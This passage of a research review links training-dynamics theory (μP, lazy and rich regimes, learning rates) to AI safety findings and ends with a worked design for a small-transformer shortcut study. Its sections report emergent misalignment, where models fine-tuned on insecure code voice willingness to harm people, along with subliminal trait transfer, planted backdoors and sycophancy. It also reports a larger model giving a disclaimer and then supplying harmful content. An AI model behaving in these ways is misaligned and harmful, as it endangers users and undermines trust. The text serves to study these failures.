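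Experiments with ResNet-18 are better evidence that relative scale matters in practice. Anguita and colleagues pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, using 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while larger initial weights in all layers reduced it. Scaling down the output layer after pretraining helped at intermediate sample sizes. In the final block, fine-tuning compressed the representation but kept it mostly within directions from pretraining, as expected in the rich regime with reuse.

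The relative scales did not always fall in the same order, and the experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared. ResNets normalize their activations, so rescaling the weights may have worked partly by changing the effective learning rate. Applying the theory to language models requires a further assumption, because developers usually keep the pretrained output layer instead of resetting it.

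### Learning rate and forgetting

The fine-tuning learning rate is easier to control than the scales set before pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each on conversations, using several constant learning rates. They compared the runs at equal training loss, so that differences would not merely reflect how closely each model had fit the data. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. The main directions in their hidden representations had also rotated further from those of the base model.

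Within a single step, the rotation grew in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. For example, if a step of size q rotates the representation by q and reduces the loss by q − q²/2, a step of 0.1 causes 1.05 units of rotation per unit of loss removed, and a step of 1 causes 2. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less change to the features than one large step.

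Rofin and colleagues describe fine-tuning as lazy at low learning rates and rich at high ones. This description is well supported for diagonal linear networks, where earlier theory showed that large steps act like a smaller initialization. In their simulations of such a network, large steps erased features that pretraining had used but fine-tuning did not need. For the language models, they inferred the regime from how much the representations rotated and did not measure the tangent kernel. The representations also rotated at low learning rates, but less.

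The effect of a fine-tuning learning rate also depends on how pretraining ended. Training at a lower learning rate remains stable at higher sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Lowering the rate near the end of pretraining therefore allows sharpness to rise, which makes a given fine-tuning rate effectively larger. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting and rotation after fine-tuning rose at the same point in pretraining.

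This could explain why longer pretraining sometimes produces a better base model but a worse fine-tuned one. The evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Even so, using the same learning rate to fine-tune checkpoints from different stages of pretraining does not ensure that they are in the same regime.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people in some of its answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

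In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

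Only two of the 12 models showed it with both seeds, and three more with one. An asterisk in the table marks a difference that was not significant. The last two columns give the latest of about 40 steps at which the difference was not yet significant, and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Parameters | Loss of alignment score | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
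| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99* and 2.06 | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34* and 2.29 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34* and 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

In the seven affected runs, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment became significant. Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance in five of the seven. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead used a learning rate of 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

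The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss of alignment across the 12 models and GPT-4o. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the effect in large ones. However, the correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-4o is an estimate from outside OpenAI. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, even after adjusting for size.

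Early stopping failed when the training task was closer to the test questions. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of training. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance. The correlation with size rose to 0.90. The models' tendency to repeat common falsehoods was a partly separate problem. It usually appeared late, and early stopping avoided it in four of the six medical cases tested.

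Calling a checkpoint "safe" only means that the test found no significant difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like its secure-code control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version. Fine-tuning had apparently changed Qwen3-235B before the ordinary test detected it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less separation between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their fine-tunes, mainly of Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but none gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss. The two results may be compatible, since a model can reach a perfect score on a task while its training loss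 is still falling. The financial data may also resemble the medical advice more than the code.

### Whether fine-tuning forms the feature or amplifies it

Misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning can come from a steady increase in an existing tendency, so its lateness does not by itself show that the model built a new feature after learning the task. Suppose that a bad answer starts with log-odds of −8 and gains 0.2 at every step. Its probability is 0.03% at the start, 0.2% after 8 steps, 2% after 20 and 50% after 40. The log-odds rise linearly throughout, but a few hundred samples taken at any point in the first 10 steps would include almost no bad answers.

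Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a tendency in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical responses, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other, and recorded the difference in its activations. These differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated domains, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore represented something about the speaker's character in a small set of directions, or subspace, shared across topics.

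Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the share at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from 0% to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the original model already had a representation that could produce the behaviour.

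The removal experiment is harder to interpret than the injection experiment, because it also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the model was being trained on. The removal may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character, not just a misaligned one. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so some of a trained model's misalignment may not depend on the subspace.

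Nadaf also measured whether the first optimizer step would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. The first step on insecure code raised their likelihood about 7% more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The first-step measurement predicted which prompts would show the most change in the model's responses over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. We would expect this if the initial gradients still described much of the later change.

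However, the first training step on ordinary chat had a larger effect than the first step on insecure code. After 375 steps, the insecure-code models did not give more misaligned answers than the educational-code models. The early effect is therefore real, but most of it is not specific to harmful data. The experiment measured the probability of bad answers, not movement along the subspace.

The evidence favours amplification in this model. Zhang and Weckauff's group also found that activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores across questions. The remaining variation could come from the training data or from something new that formed during fine-tuning. Nadaf did not examine the base model, so it is unclear whether pretraining or later instruction training created the subspace.

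None of these three studies measured the tangent kernel or trained a linearized copy of the model, so the link to the lazy regime is an inference. If a copy linearized at the original weights became equally misaligned, the misalignment would not require new features. If the copy learned the narrow task but stayed aligned elsewhere, feature changes would be a likely cause of the misalignment.

### Subliminal learning

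In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, if a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. They found that this generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which for language models usually means the same pretrained model.

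A first-order argument explains why. Let both start at w₀, and let the teacher take a small step Δ that gives it the trait. On an unrelated input x, the teacher's output then changes by about g · Δ, where g = ∇f(x; w₀). If the student takes one gradient step to match this output under squared error, its weights move by

η(g · Δ)g.

The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's step is η(g · Δ)², which is never negative. Suppose Δ = (3, 1) and g = (1, −1). Then g · Δ = 2, and the student moves in the direction (2, −2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap with Δ is still positive. If g were (1, −3), the overlap would be zero and the student would not move.

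If the teacher's step was a gradient step on its own loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the input x is unrelated to the teacher's task. When the two models start from different weights, their gradients differ and the overlap can be positive or negative.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, developed this argument for a network with two sets of outputs. The teacher trains only its ten digit outputs on MNIST. The student then learns to match only the teacher's other, auxiliary outputs on random noise. After one idealized teacher step and one student step, the student's digit outputs change by

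−ηη_T · MMᵀe.

Here η and η_T are the learning rates of the student and teacher, and e is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs. The matrix M combines the tangent kernel of the shared hidden layers with the weights of both output layers. Since MMᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, the change cannot oppose the correction that the teacher received.

In their experiment, the student classified 75% of digits correctly without seeing any digits or labels during training. With different initial weights, its accuracy was 9.5%, about chance. Freezing the shared layers also reduced accuracy to chance, while freezing the output layers left it at 73%. Accuracy rose with the number of auxiliary outputs up to about ten, as expected if these outputs limit how much information can pass through M.

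Real training takes many steps, during which the gradients drift and other training examples add terms that MMᵀ does not describe. Li and colleagues argue that these terms average out while the useful term accumulates, but they do not prove it. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they transferred a preference for cats to a student through lists of numbers. The student chose cats in 91% of answers, compared with 3% for a control. This shows that transfer can be strong in a language model, but it does not show that their kernel explains the transfer.

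Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, proposes a different explanation for how some traits pass between language models. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last hidden layer, so the output weights of different tokens overlap. Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities for other tokens can therefore also raise the probability of the token the teacher prefers. In Madl's experiments, this effect did not depend on a shared initialization. Removing the overlap between the preferred token's output weights and those of its neighbours almost stopped the transfer, while random edits of the same size did not.

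The same study supports the gradient argument in other cases. In a small network like that of Li and colleagues, the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's total movement predicted the amount of transfer (rank correlation of about 0.95). Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, also passed between language models mainly through the hidden layers, so the route seems to depend on the trait.

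Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute the transfer of animal preferences to arbitrary connections in the weights that the teacher and student share. If so, adding the same random noise to both models should create more such connections and strengthen the transfer. The noise strengthened it by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation accounts for the need for a shared starting point better than Madl's token overlap does. But Madl's students learned from the teacher's probabilities, while Hadley and Gultepe's trained on sampled numbers, so both explanations could be correct.

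Subliminal learning does not require the whole run to be lazy. The one-step argument holds for any smooth network if the steps are small enough, even if the network later learns features. A fixed kernel would extend the argument to many steps, and Madl describes the linear approximation behind the angle measurement as belonging to the lazy regime. It is still unknown whether language models stay close enough to their shared starting weights during subliminal learning for that approximation to hold.

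## Whether small-model safety findings hold in larger models

Some of the fine-tuning results depended on model size, and emergent misalignment was generally stronger in the largest models. As a network grows, its best hyperparameters, loss curve, internal representations, and behaviour (such as refusing harmful requests or deceiving a user) might each stay the same, but one staying the same does not imply that the next will.

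The best learning rate can stay the same across widths while the loss keeps improving, or when the hidden layers never train at all. Models with nearly equal losses can also behave differently. Suppose two models predict a 10,000-token test text equally well except at one token, where a request is refused. If one model gives the refusal a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, their losses on that token differ by about 2.2, but their average losses differ by only 0.0002. The sorting transformers described earlier are a real example. They all sorted lists of 16 perfectly, but only some could sort longer ones.

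Representations are closer to behaviour, but a model can represent that a request is harmful and still comply. In Nadaf's experiment, for instance, the original model already contained directions that could produce misaligned answers, but it gave no such answers.

### Predictions and representations at different widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks behave consistently across widths under μP. They trained residual networks on images and transformers on text, changing the width but not the data or the number of steps. They compared the losses, the outputs on individual held-out examples, the similarities between inputs in the hidden layers, and the transformers' attention patterns. They used the widest network as the reference because an infinitely wide one can't be trained.

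Early in training, sufficiently wide networks agreed closely on all of these. Agreement on individual examples is stronger evidence than equal loss, because two networks can make the same number of errors on different images. The width at which the loss curves nearly coincided depended on the task:

| Data | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (small images) | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
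| ImageNet (photographs) | Four passes, with heavily altered copies | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | One pass | About 4,000 |

The networks did not agree in this way under the NTK parameterization. On a simple task, the loss curves under standard parameterization also differed between widths.

On ImageNet and text, the narrower networks gradually fell behind as training went on, so the width needed for agreement grows with training time. Part of the gap comes from random initial weights, which make the outputs vary from seed to seed. The variance is inversely proportional to width, so a network 16 times as wide typically deviates a quarter as much. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes this variation, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. Running more seeds therefore gives a better estimate of how narrow networks behave, but doesn't show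 how a wide one would.

Vyas and colleagues traced the cause of this remaining gap in lazy networks learning a quadratic function. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, which set the learning speeds, were almost the same at every width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along the eigenfunctions that the network learns slowly. The final kernels of their image classifiers showed the same pattern.

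Repeating the data weakened the agreement across widths further. When the networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their training losses still differed by width, even among wide networks, although their test losses nearly agreed. When half the labels in a smaller data set were wrong, test performance also depended on width, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. Narrow networks are therefore a less reliable guide to wider ones in studies that repeat their data, as grokking experiments do.

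Two further limits matter for misgeneralization. The held-out examples came from the same source as the training data, so the agreement may not extend to inputs where a shortcut fails. The comparison also held training time fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. A network 16 times as wide has about 256 times as many parameters, so at a constant number of tokens per parameter it would train on about 256 times as much text. Vyas and colleagues say that their study does not cover this case.

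Later work has not settled how closely finite networks follow their infinite-width limits. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* reviews evidence that finite μP networks stay close to their limit over long periods, in both the learned function and the curvature of the loss, but it calls long training times "much less understood". Simon and colleagues describe a widespread belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that finite networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones. They list it as an open question and say a general benefit that only finite size could provide would refute it.

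Language models of different sizes follow similar paths through training in at least one respect. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Over training, the models came to rely on longer runs of preceding words. These patterns were consistent across three architectures and two data sets, but whether a model refuses or deceives could easily depend on the small share of variation that the three quantities don't explain.

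According to Simon and colleagues, many studies find that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow and improve. But they also cite a 2026 result that this convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

### Transferring uncertainty estimates

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty could help with safety, for instance by showing when it should decline to answer. The Laplace approximation is one way to get this estimate. It puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and measures how much the predictions vary across it. The result depends on a setting called the prior precision, λ. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their trained values, which reduces the estimated uncertainty. Finding a good λ takes many evaluations, each of which requires a lot of computation for a large network.

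Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σ Transfer*, found that μP does not keep the best λ constant across widths. The earlier linear network f(x) = (v · u)x shows why. If every weight varies independently with variance 1/λ, the output for x = 1 has a variance of about

(u · u + v · v)/λ.

Under μP, u · u is about n and v · v is about 1/n, so this variance is roughly n/λ. At the same λ, it is 32 times as large at width 4,096 as at width 128. Giving each layer its own prior variance fixes this. Multiplying u's prior variance by n and dividing v's by n makes each term contribute about 1/λ at every width.

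With this correction, Bergna and colleagues chose λ on an MNIST network of width 128 and used it at width 4,096. Searching on the small network was about 5,000 times faster than searching on the large one and raised the test loss by only 0.002. When they transferred λ from a public language model with 1 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the loss rose by less than 0.0001 on average over ten tasks, but the median search was only 2.3 times faster.

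The MNIST networks were trained for the study under μP, so the width comparison is well controlled. The language models were public ones whose training was outside the study's control. The main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth after a fixed number of training steps, so it does not guarantee the result for the language models.

They also proved that two sufficiently wide networks will make the same decision, such as whether to abstain, if one option scores clearly higher than the others. That decision may still be wrong, since both networks can be confident in the same error if they rely on the same shortcut.

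### Predicting how well safety probes will work

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to flag content such as harmful requests. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from Anthropic and the University of Washington, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether results on small models can predict how well a probe will work on a larger one. They used 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built six data sets with up to a million labels each. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, which made it harder for a probe to succeed by spotting suspicious vocabulary.

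They define a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the error with plenty of labels was close to

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size thus cuts the error by 14%. With only D labels, the error is higher:

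E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400/(3,400 + D√N).

With 10,000 labels, this gives an error of about 0.14 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for a 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore need fewer labels to match a given error, and can reach a lower final error.

To test the formulas, Wu and Wei fitted them to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error at the next size. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. The formulas predict well, but being off by 0.02 is substantial when the best probe on the largest Qwen model had an error of 0.056.

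The formulas have to be refitted for each family. A tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 but by about 21% in Ministral-3. Wu and Wei used released models, so they could not hold the parameterization or training recipe constant and cannot tell why the families differ. Fine-tuning did not remove the trend in Qwen2.5, the one family where they could check it at every size. With a simpler probe, the exponent was 0.30 for the instruction-trained models and 0.27 for the base models.

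These results show what a probe can detect, not how the model behaves. In the sycophancy data, for example, the model is given a prepared conversation in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. The model's own tendency to flatter users is not measured. Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, so it could become both easier to detect and more common as models grow.

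### Small "analog" models

If findings transferred reliably, outsiders could study a small relative of a model that a company keeps secret. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish an analog with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture, use the same data and objectives, and also be trained on the large model's outputs (distillation). They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759.

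The main evidence is about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In a 2025 study, Oozeer and colleagues used a small network to translate a vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters into the activations of models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The vector suppressed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and reduced its success rate in the larger models from about 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues translated seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for that model. Oozeer is also an author of the policy proposal.

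These transfers are real, but they spanned at most an eightfold difference in model size, while the proposal allows 20- to 200-fold. Lee and colleagues found similar token embeddings in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but similar representations don't show whether an intervention that works in a small model also works in a larger one.

Fitting the translation also requires access to the large model's activations or embeddings. An outsider with only the analog could develop a vector, but the laboratory would have to translate and test it. In the backdoor experiment, the researchers already knew that the larger models had the unwanted behaviour, so removing it successfully does not show that they could have predicted it from the small model.

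Distillation may itself change the behaviour that outsiders want to study. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. Among models with the same base architecture, *aiXamine* (2026) found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 produced representations almost unrelated to the base model's, while another method largely preserved them. Steering vectors from an analog could therefore transfer well or badly depending on how the laboratory made it.

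The proposal requires training scripts or equivalent documentation for the analog, which could reveal its initialization and learning rates, but it does not require both models to learn features equally strongly. Unless outsiders also had these details for the large model, they could not tell whether the two had trained in a comparable regime. The analog would still be useful for developing tools and finding possible failures, but finding no failures in it would be weak evidence that the large model is safe.

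### Unsafe behaviour that increases with size

Sometimes a larger model behaves less safely than a smaller one from the same family. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, wrote new test prompts with the help of a language model, using documented AI incidents as the basis for harmful requests. Google's Gemma-3 models gave these results:

| Result on new prompts | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
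|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| Private data withheld | 29.8% | 25.4% |
| Harmless borderline requests answered | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Factual questions without a false answer | 46.4% | 85.6% |

The larger model was far better at answering factual questions, but it gave unsafe responses to 14.5% of harmful requests, compared with 6.2% for the smaller model. The two models scored almost equally on established public safety tests, at 93.3% and 92.2%. In a separate set of conversations, Deniz and colleagues found that the larger model often gave an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full.

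The larger model also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may come from a general tendency to comply. Another part may come from the small model trying to help but lacking the ability to produce anything dangerous. Two sizes are too few to tell whether safety declines steadily between them or falls at some point and then recovers.

*aiXamine*, by contrast, compares models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concludes that models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. Deniz and colleagues used its public leaderboard as their baseline and argue that its safety score mixes two different measures. Seven of its tests reward refusal, while two check the output for harmful language. Across models, the combined score had almost no correlation with safety on the new prompts (−0.016), but the average of the seven refusal tests had a correlation of 0.670.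 A trend with model size can therefore depend on how a benchmark measures safety.

Other model families show mixed trends as well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites results for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text. As model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, use of language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Measuring only one of these would have given a misleading picture of how safety changes with size. According to the same paper, most comparable studies use only two to five sizes or mix different families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters.

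The Gemma and Qwen comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. *aiXamine* treats the models in a family as differing only in size because they share an architecture and post-training, but this ignores differences in initialization, learning rates and the amount of pretraining. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), standard parameterization is still dominant in practice. Features may therefore have changed more at some sizes than at others, even within one family.

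*LpWM* (2026), a study outside safety research, addresses this problem in world models, which predict how an environment will change. It studies representations of 384 to 4,096 dimensions and uses μP because, with a single learning rate, an effect of width on optimization could have looked like an effect on the representations. The comparisons of refusal and sycophancy lack this safeguard. They are good evidence about the particular models people use, but weaker evidence about the effects of size.

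### Whether parameterization matters to safety

Some researchers doubt that μP by itself has any bearing on safety, because it does not predict which features a network will learn. On this view, it helps safety only by discouraging people from using the kernel limit as a model of real networks.

None of the evidence above links μP to safer or less safe behaviour, so it gives no basis for using μP to predict how safe a model will be. But μP is useful as an experimental control, and the width comparisons by Vyas and colleagues depended on that control.

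A second objection is that μP makes networks harder to understand. Under the NTK parameterization, theorists can calculate how a finite network's features change as a series in the ratio of depth to width. For the GPT-3 model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, this ratio is about 0.008, so keeping only the first correction should leave an error on the order of the ratio's square, about 0.00006. There is no similarly convenient series for μP, in which the weights interact strongly. Someone who cares about safety might therefore prefer the NTK parameterization.

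Critics reply that the series is most accurate when the network learns few new features, so the analysis gains accuracy by leaving out the learning that worries safety researchers. Defenders answer that features still change during training if depth grows in proportion to width, though they accept that results then vary more between random seeds.

The experiments support the critics. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* cites findings that finite networks depart from the kernel limit after a few training steps, especially with cross-entropy loss. But long runs are hard to analyse under μP too. The standard correction to its infinite-width limit predicts that the effect of finite width shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width. Vyas and colleagues found that, late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank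 as a different power of 1/n on each task, and neither exponent was close to 1. Vaintrob and Greenspan's doubts about assigning real models to any infinite-width regime apply to both approaches.

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that a technology is hard to regulate if we cannot clearly describe it, and that a theory of training could provide a foundation for interpretability research. For example, it could establish when features correspond to directions in activation space and explain why a mechanism forms during training. They also want a theory that humans can understand, so that overseeing AI does not depend entirely on other AI systems.

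They accept that such a theory would be too low-level to explain what a model's features mean without help from interpretability, and that the theory behind μP does not fully explain why it works so well at ordinary widths. So far, the case for theory as a foundation for safety rests mostly on what it might achieve. The probe formulas, the most successful predictions across model sizes described here, came from fitting curves to measurements. A theory of training that predicted their exponents in advance would make the case much stronger, but Simon and colleagues still list predicting the exponents for ordinary loss as an open problem.

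## Designing a small-model study that can be extrapolated

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether a mitigation stops small transformers from adopting a shortcut, and whether it would still work in a wider model. The task comes from a real experiment, but most of the rates below are assumptions. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In most training examples, the largest number had the same parity as the sum, so a network could do well using only the largest number.

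The mitigation is to include more training examples where the shortcut fails. The shortcut gives the right answer in 99% of training examples in the control runs and 90% in the mitigated runs. Lowering this share much further could make models less likely to learn the intended rule. Among Chou and Hoang's models with two layers and two attention heads, 77% learned the sum rule when the shortcut worked in 90% of examples, 43% when it worked in 70%, and none when it worked in 50%. At 50% the shortcut is no better than guessing, so the models that failed had probably memorized examples instead of adopting the shortcut. The study therefore has to distinguish models that adopt the shortcut from models that learn neither the shortcut nor the intended rule.

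### Setting up the runs

The researcher first writes down a falsifiable claim: the extra exceptions reduce the share of two-layer transformers that adopt the shortcut, and still do so at the target width of 4,096. She trains at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For a fixed number of steps, the compute a run needs grows roughly with the square of the width. If a run at width 128 takes 1 unit of compute, the others take 4, 16 and 64, and a run at the target width takes 1,024.

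Depth and the number of heads should stay fixed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 270 transformers that learned to classify bracket sequences. Of the 66 that followed a simple counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer. Width had little effect. In Chou and Hoang's task, when the shortcut worked in 90% of examples, 16 of 30 two-layer models with one head learned the sum rule, compared with 23 of 30 with two heads. The researcher uses one head and lets it widen. Based on the one-head result, she expects about half of the mitigated runs to adopt the shortcut, and she assumes that 80% of the control runs will.

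Her main runs use μP with a base width of 128. A second set uses standard parameterization, with one learning rate for all layers. The two parameterizations are the same at the base width, so both sets can use the same runs at that width.

She tunes at width 128, using the loss on new examples from the training distribution. Choosing settings by their results on the shortcut test would bias the tuning toward one outcome. Suppose the search gives a learning rate η of 0.003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. At width 1,024, μP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate to 0.000375, and she raises their weight decay to 0.8 to keep ηλ at 0.0003. Weight decay acts over a timescale of 1/(ηλ), or about 3,300 steps, so a run of 60,000 steps is more than long enough for it to take effect.

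A short sweep at width 1,024 should check that the best learning rate has not moved. In this sweep she can hold the learning rates of the input layer, biases and gains fixed, as Kosson and colleagues did, since only the other layers' rates depend on width. The best rate can drift even under μP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that it fell with width when wider models also trained for longer and ηλ stayed fixed. Lowering ηλ as 1/n² reduced the drift, though the paper notes that this rule has no first-principles justification. In this study every width trains for the same number of steps, so a fixed ηλ is a reasonable choice. The standard runs need their own learning-rate search at width 1,024.

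She also tries output scales α of 0.1, 1 and 10, each with its own learning rate and an output of zero at the start.

To find the onset of each feature, she refits the output layer at each checkpoint, once to predict whether the largest number is odd and once to predict whether the sum is odd. She uses sequences in which the two answers agree half the time, because on the mitigated training data a network that had learned only the shortcut would still predict the sum's parity with 90% accuracy. Onset is the first of three consecutive checkpoints with accuracy above 75%, which is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. She sets this threshold before the main runs and later checks whether 65% or 85% would change the conclusions.

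A pilot with a few seeds shows roughly when onset occurs. If it falls between steps 2,000 and 5,000, a researcher might save a checkpoint every 100 steps from 1,000 to 8,000 and less often elsewhere. Chou and Hoang instead saved one whenever accuracy on the exceptions changed by ten percentage points, which can miss features that form before behaviour changes.

The final test uses only sequences on which the shortcut fails. The network follows the shortcut if its accuracy is near 0%, the sum rule if it is near 100%, and neither if it is near 50%. Chou and Hoang counted a run as successful if it got every such sequence right at any logged point in training. With a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of 30 runs did so, but 15 of those later fell back nearly to the shortcut's accuracy. The researcher therefore judges each run by its last several checkpoints.

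Such a test matters even more if the training data contain no exceptions. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), a shortcut based on position fits every training sequence because two lengths are always equal in training, but it fails when they differ. The paper proves that sufficiently diverse training data prevent the shortcut, so a study like this could test data diversity as another mitigation.

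### How many runs

Four widths, two parameterizations, three output scales and ten seeds make 4 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 240 runs. To find out whether ten seeds are enough, the researcher can use a formula from Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The number of seeds per condition needed to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ is

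n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives 80% power at the 5% level, so a study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 50% and 80%, n is 7.85 × 0.41 / 0.09, or about 36. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 39. Using 36 seeds for each of the 24 conditions takes 864 runs, but with only ten seeds per condition, the study would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

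The 864 runs cover only half the study, because the grid has no control. Running every condition with and without the mitigation takes 1,728 runs, which use as much compute as 36,720 runs at width 128.

The calculation also covers only whether the mitigation works at one width. Testing the claim that its effect persists requires comparing the effects at two widths. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a balanced experiment estimates such a difference with twice the standard error of a main effect. Suppose the mitigation lowers shortcut adoption from 80% to 50% at width 128 and does nothing at width 1,024. Detecting that change takes 64 seeds in each of the four conditions. If the effect only halves, detecting the change takes about 280 seeds per condition. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly reports that detecting a 70% reduction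 in an effect requires four times as many subjects per condition as the original study.

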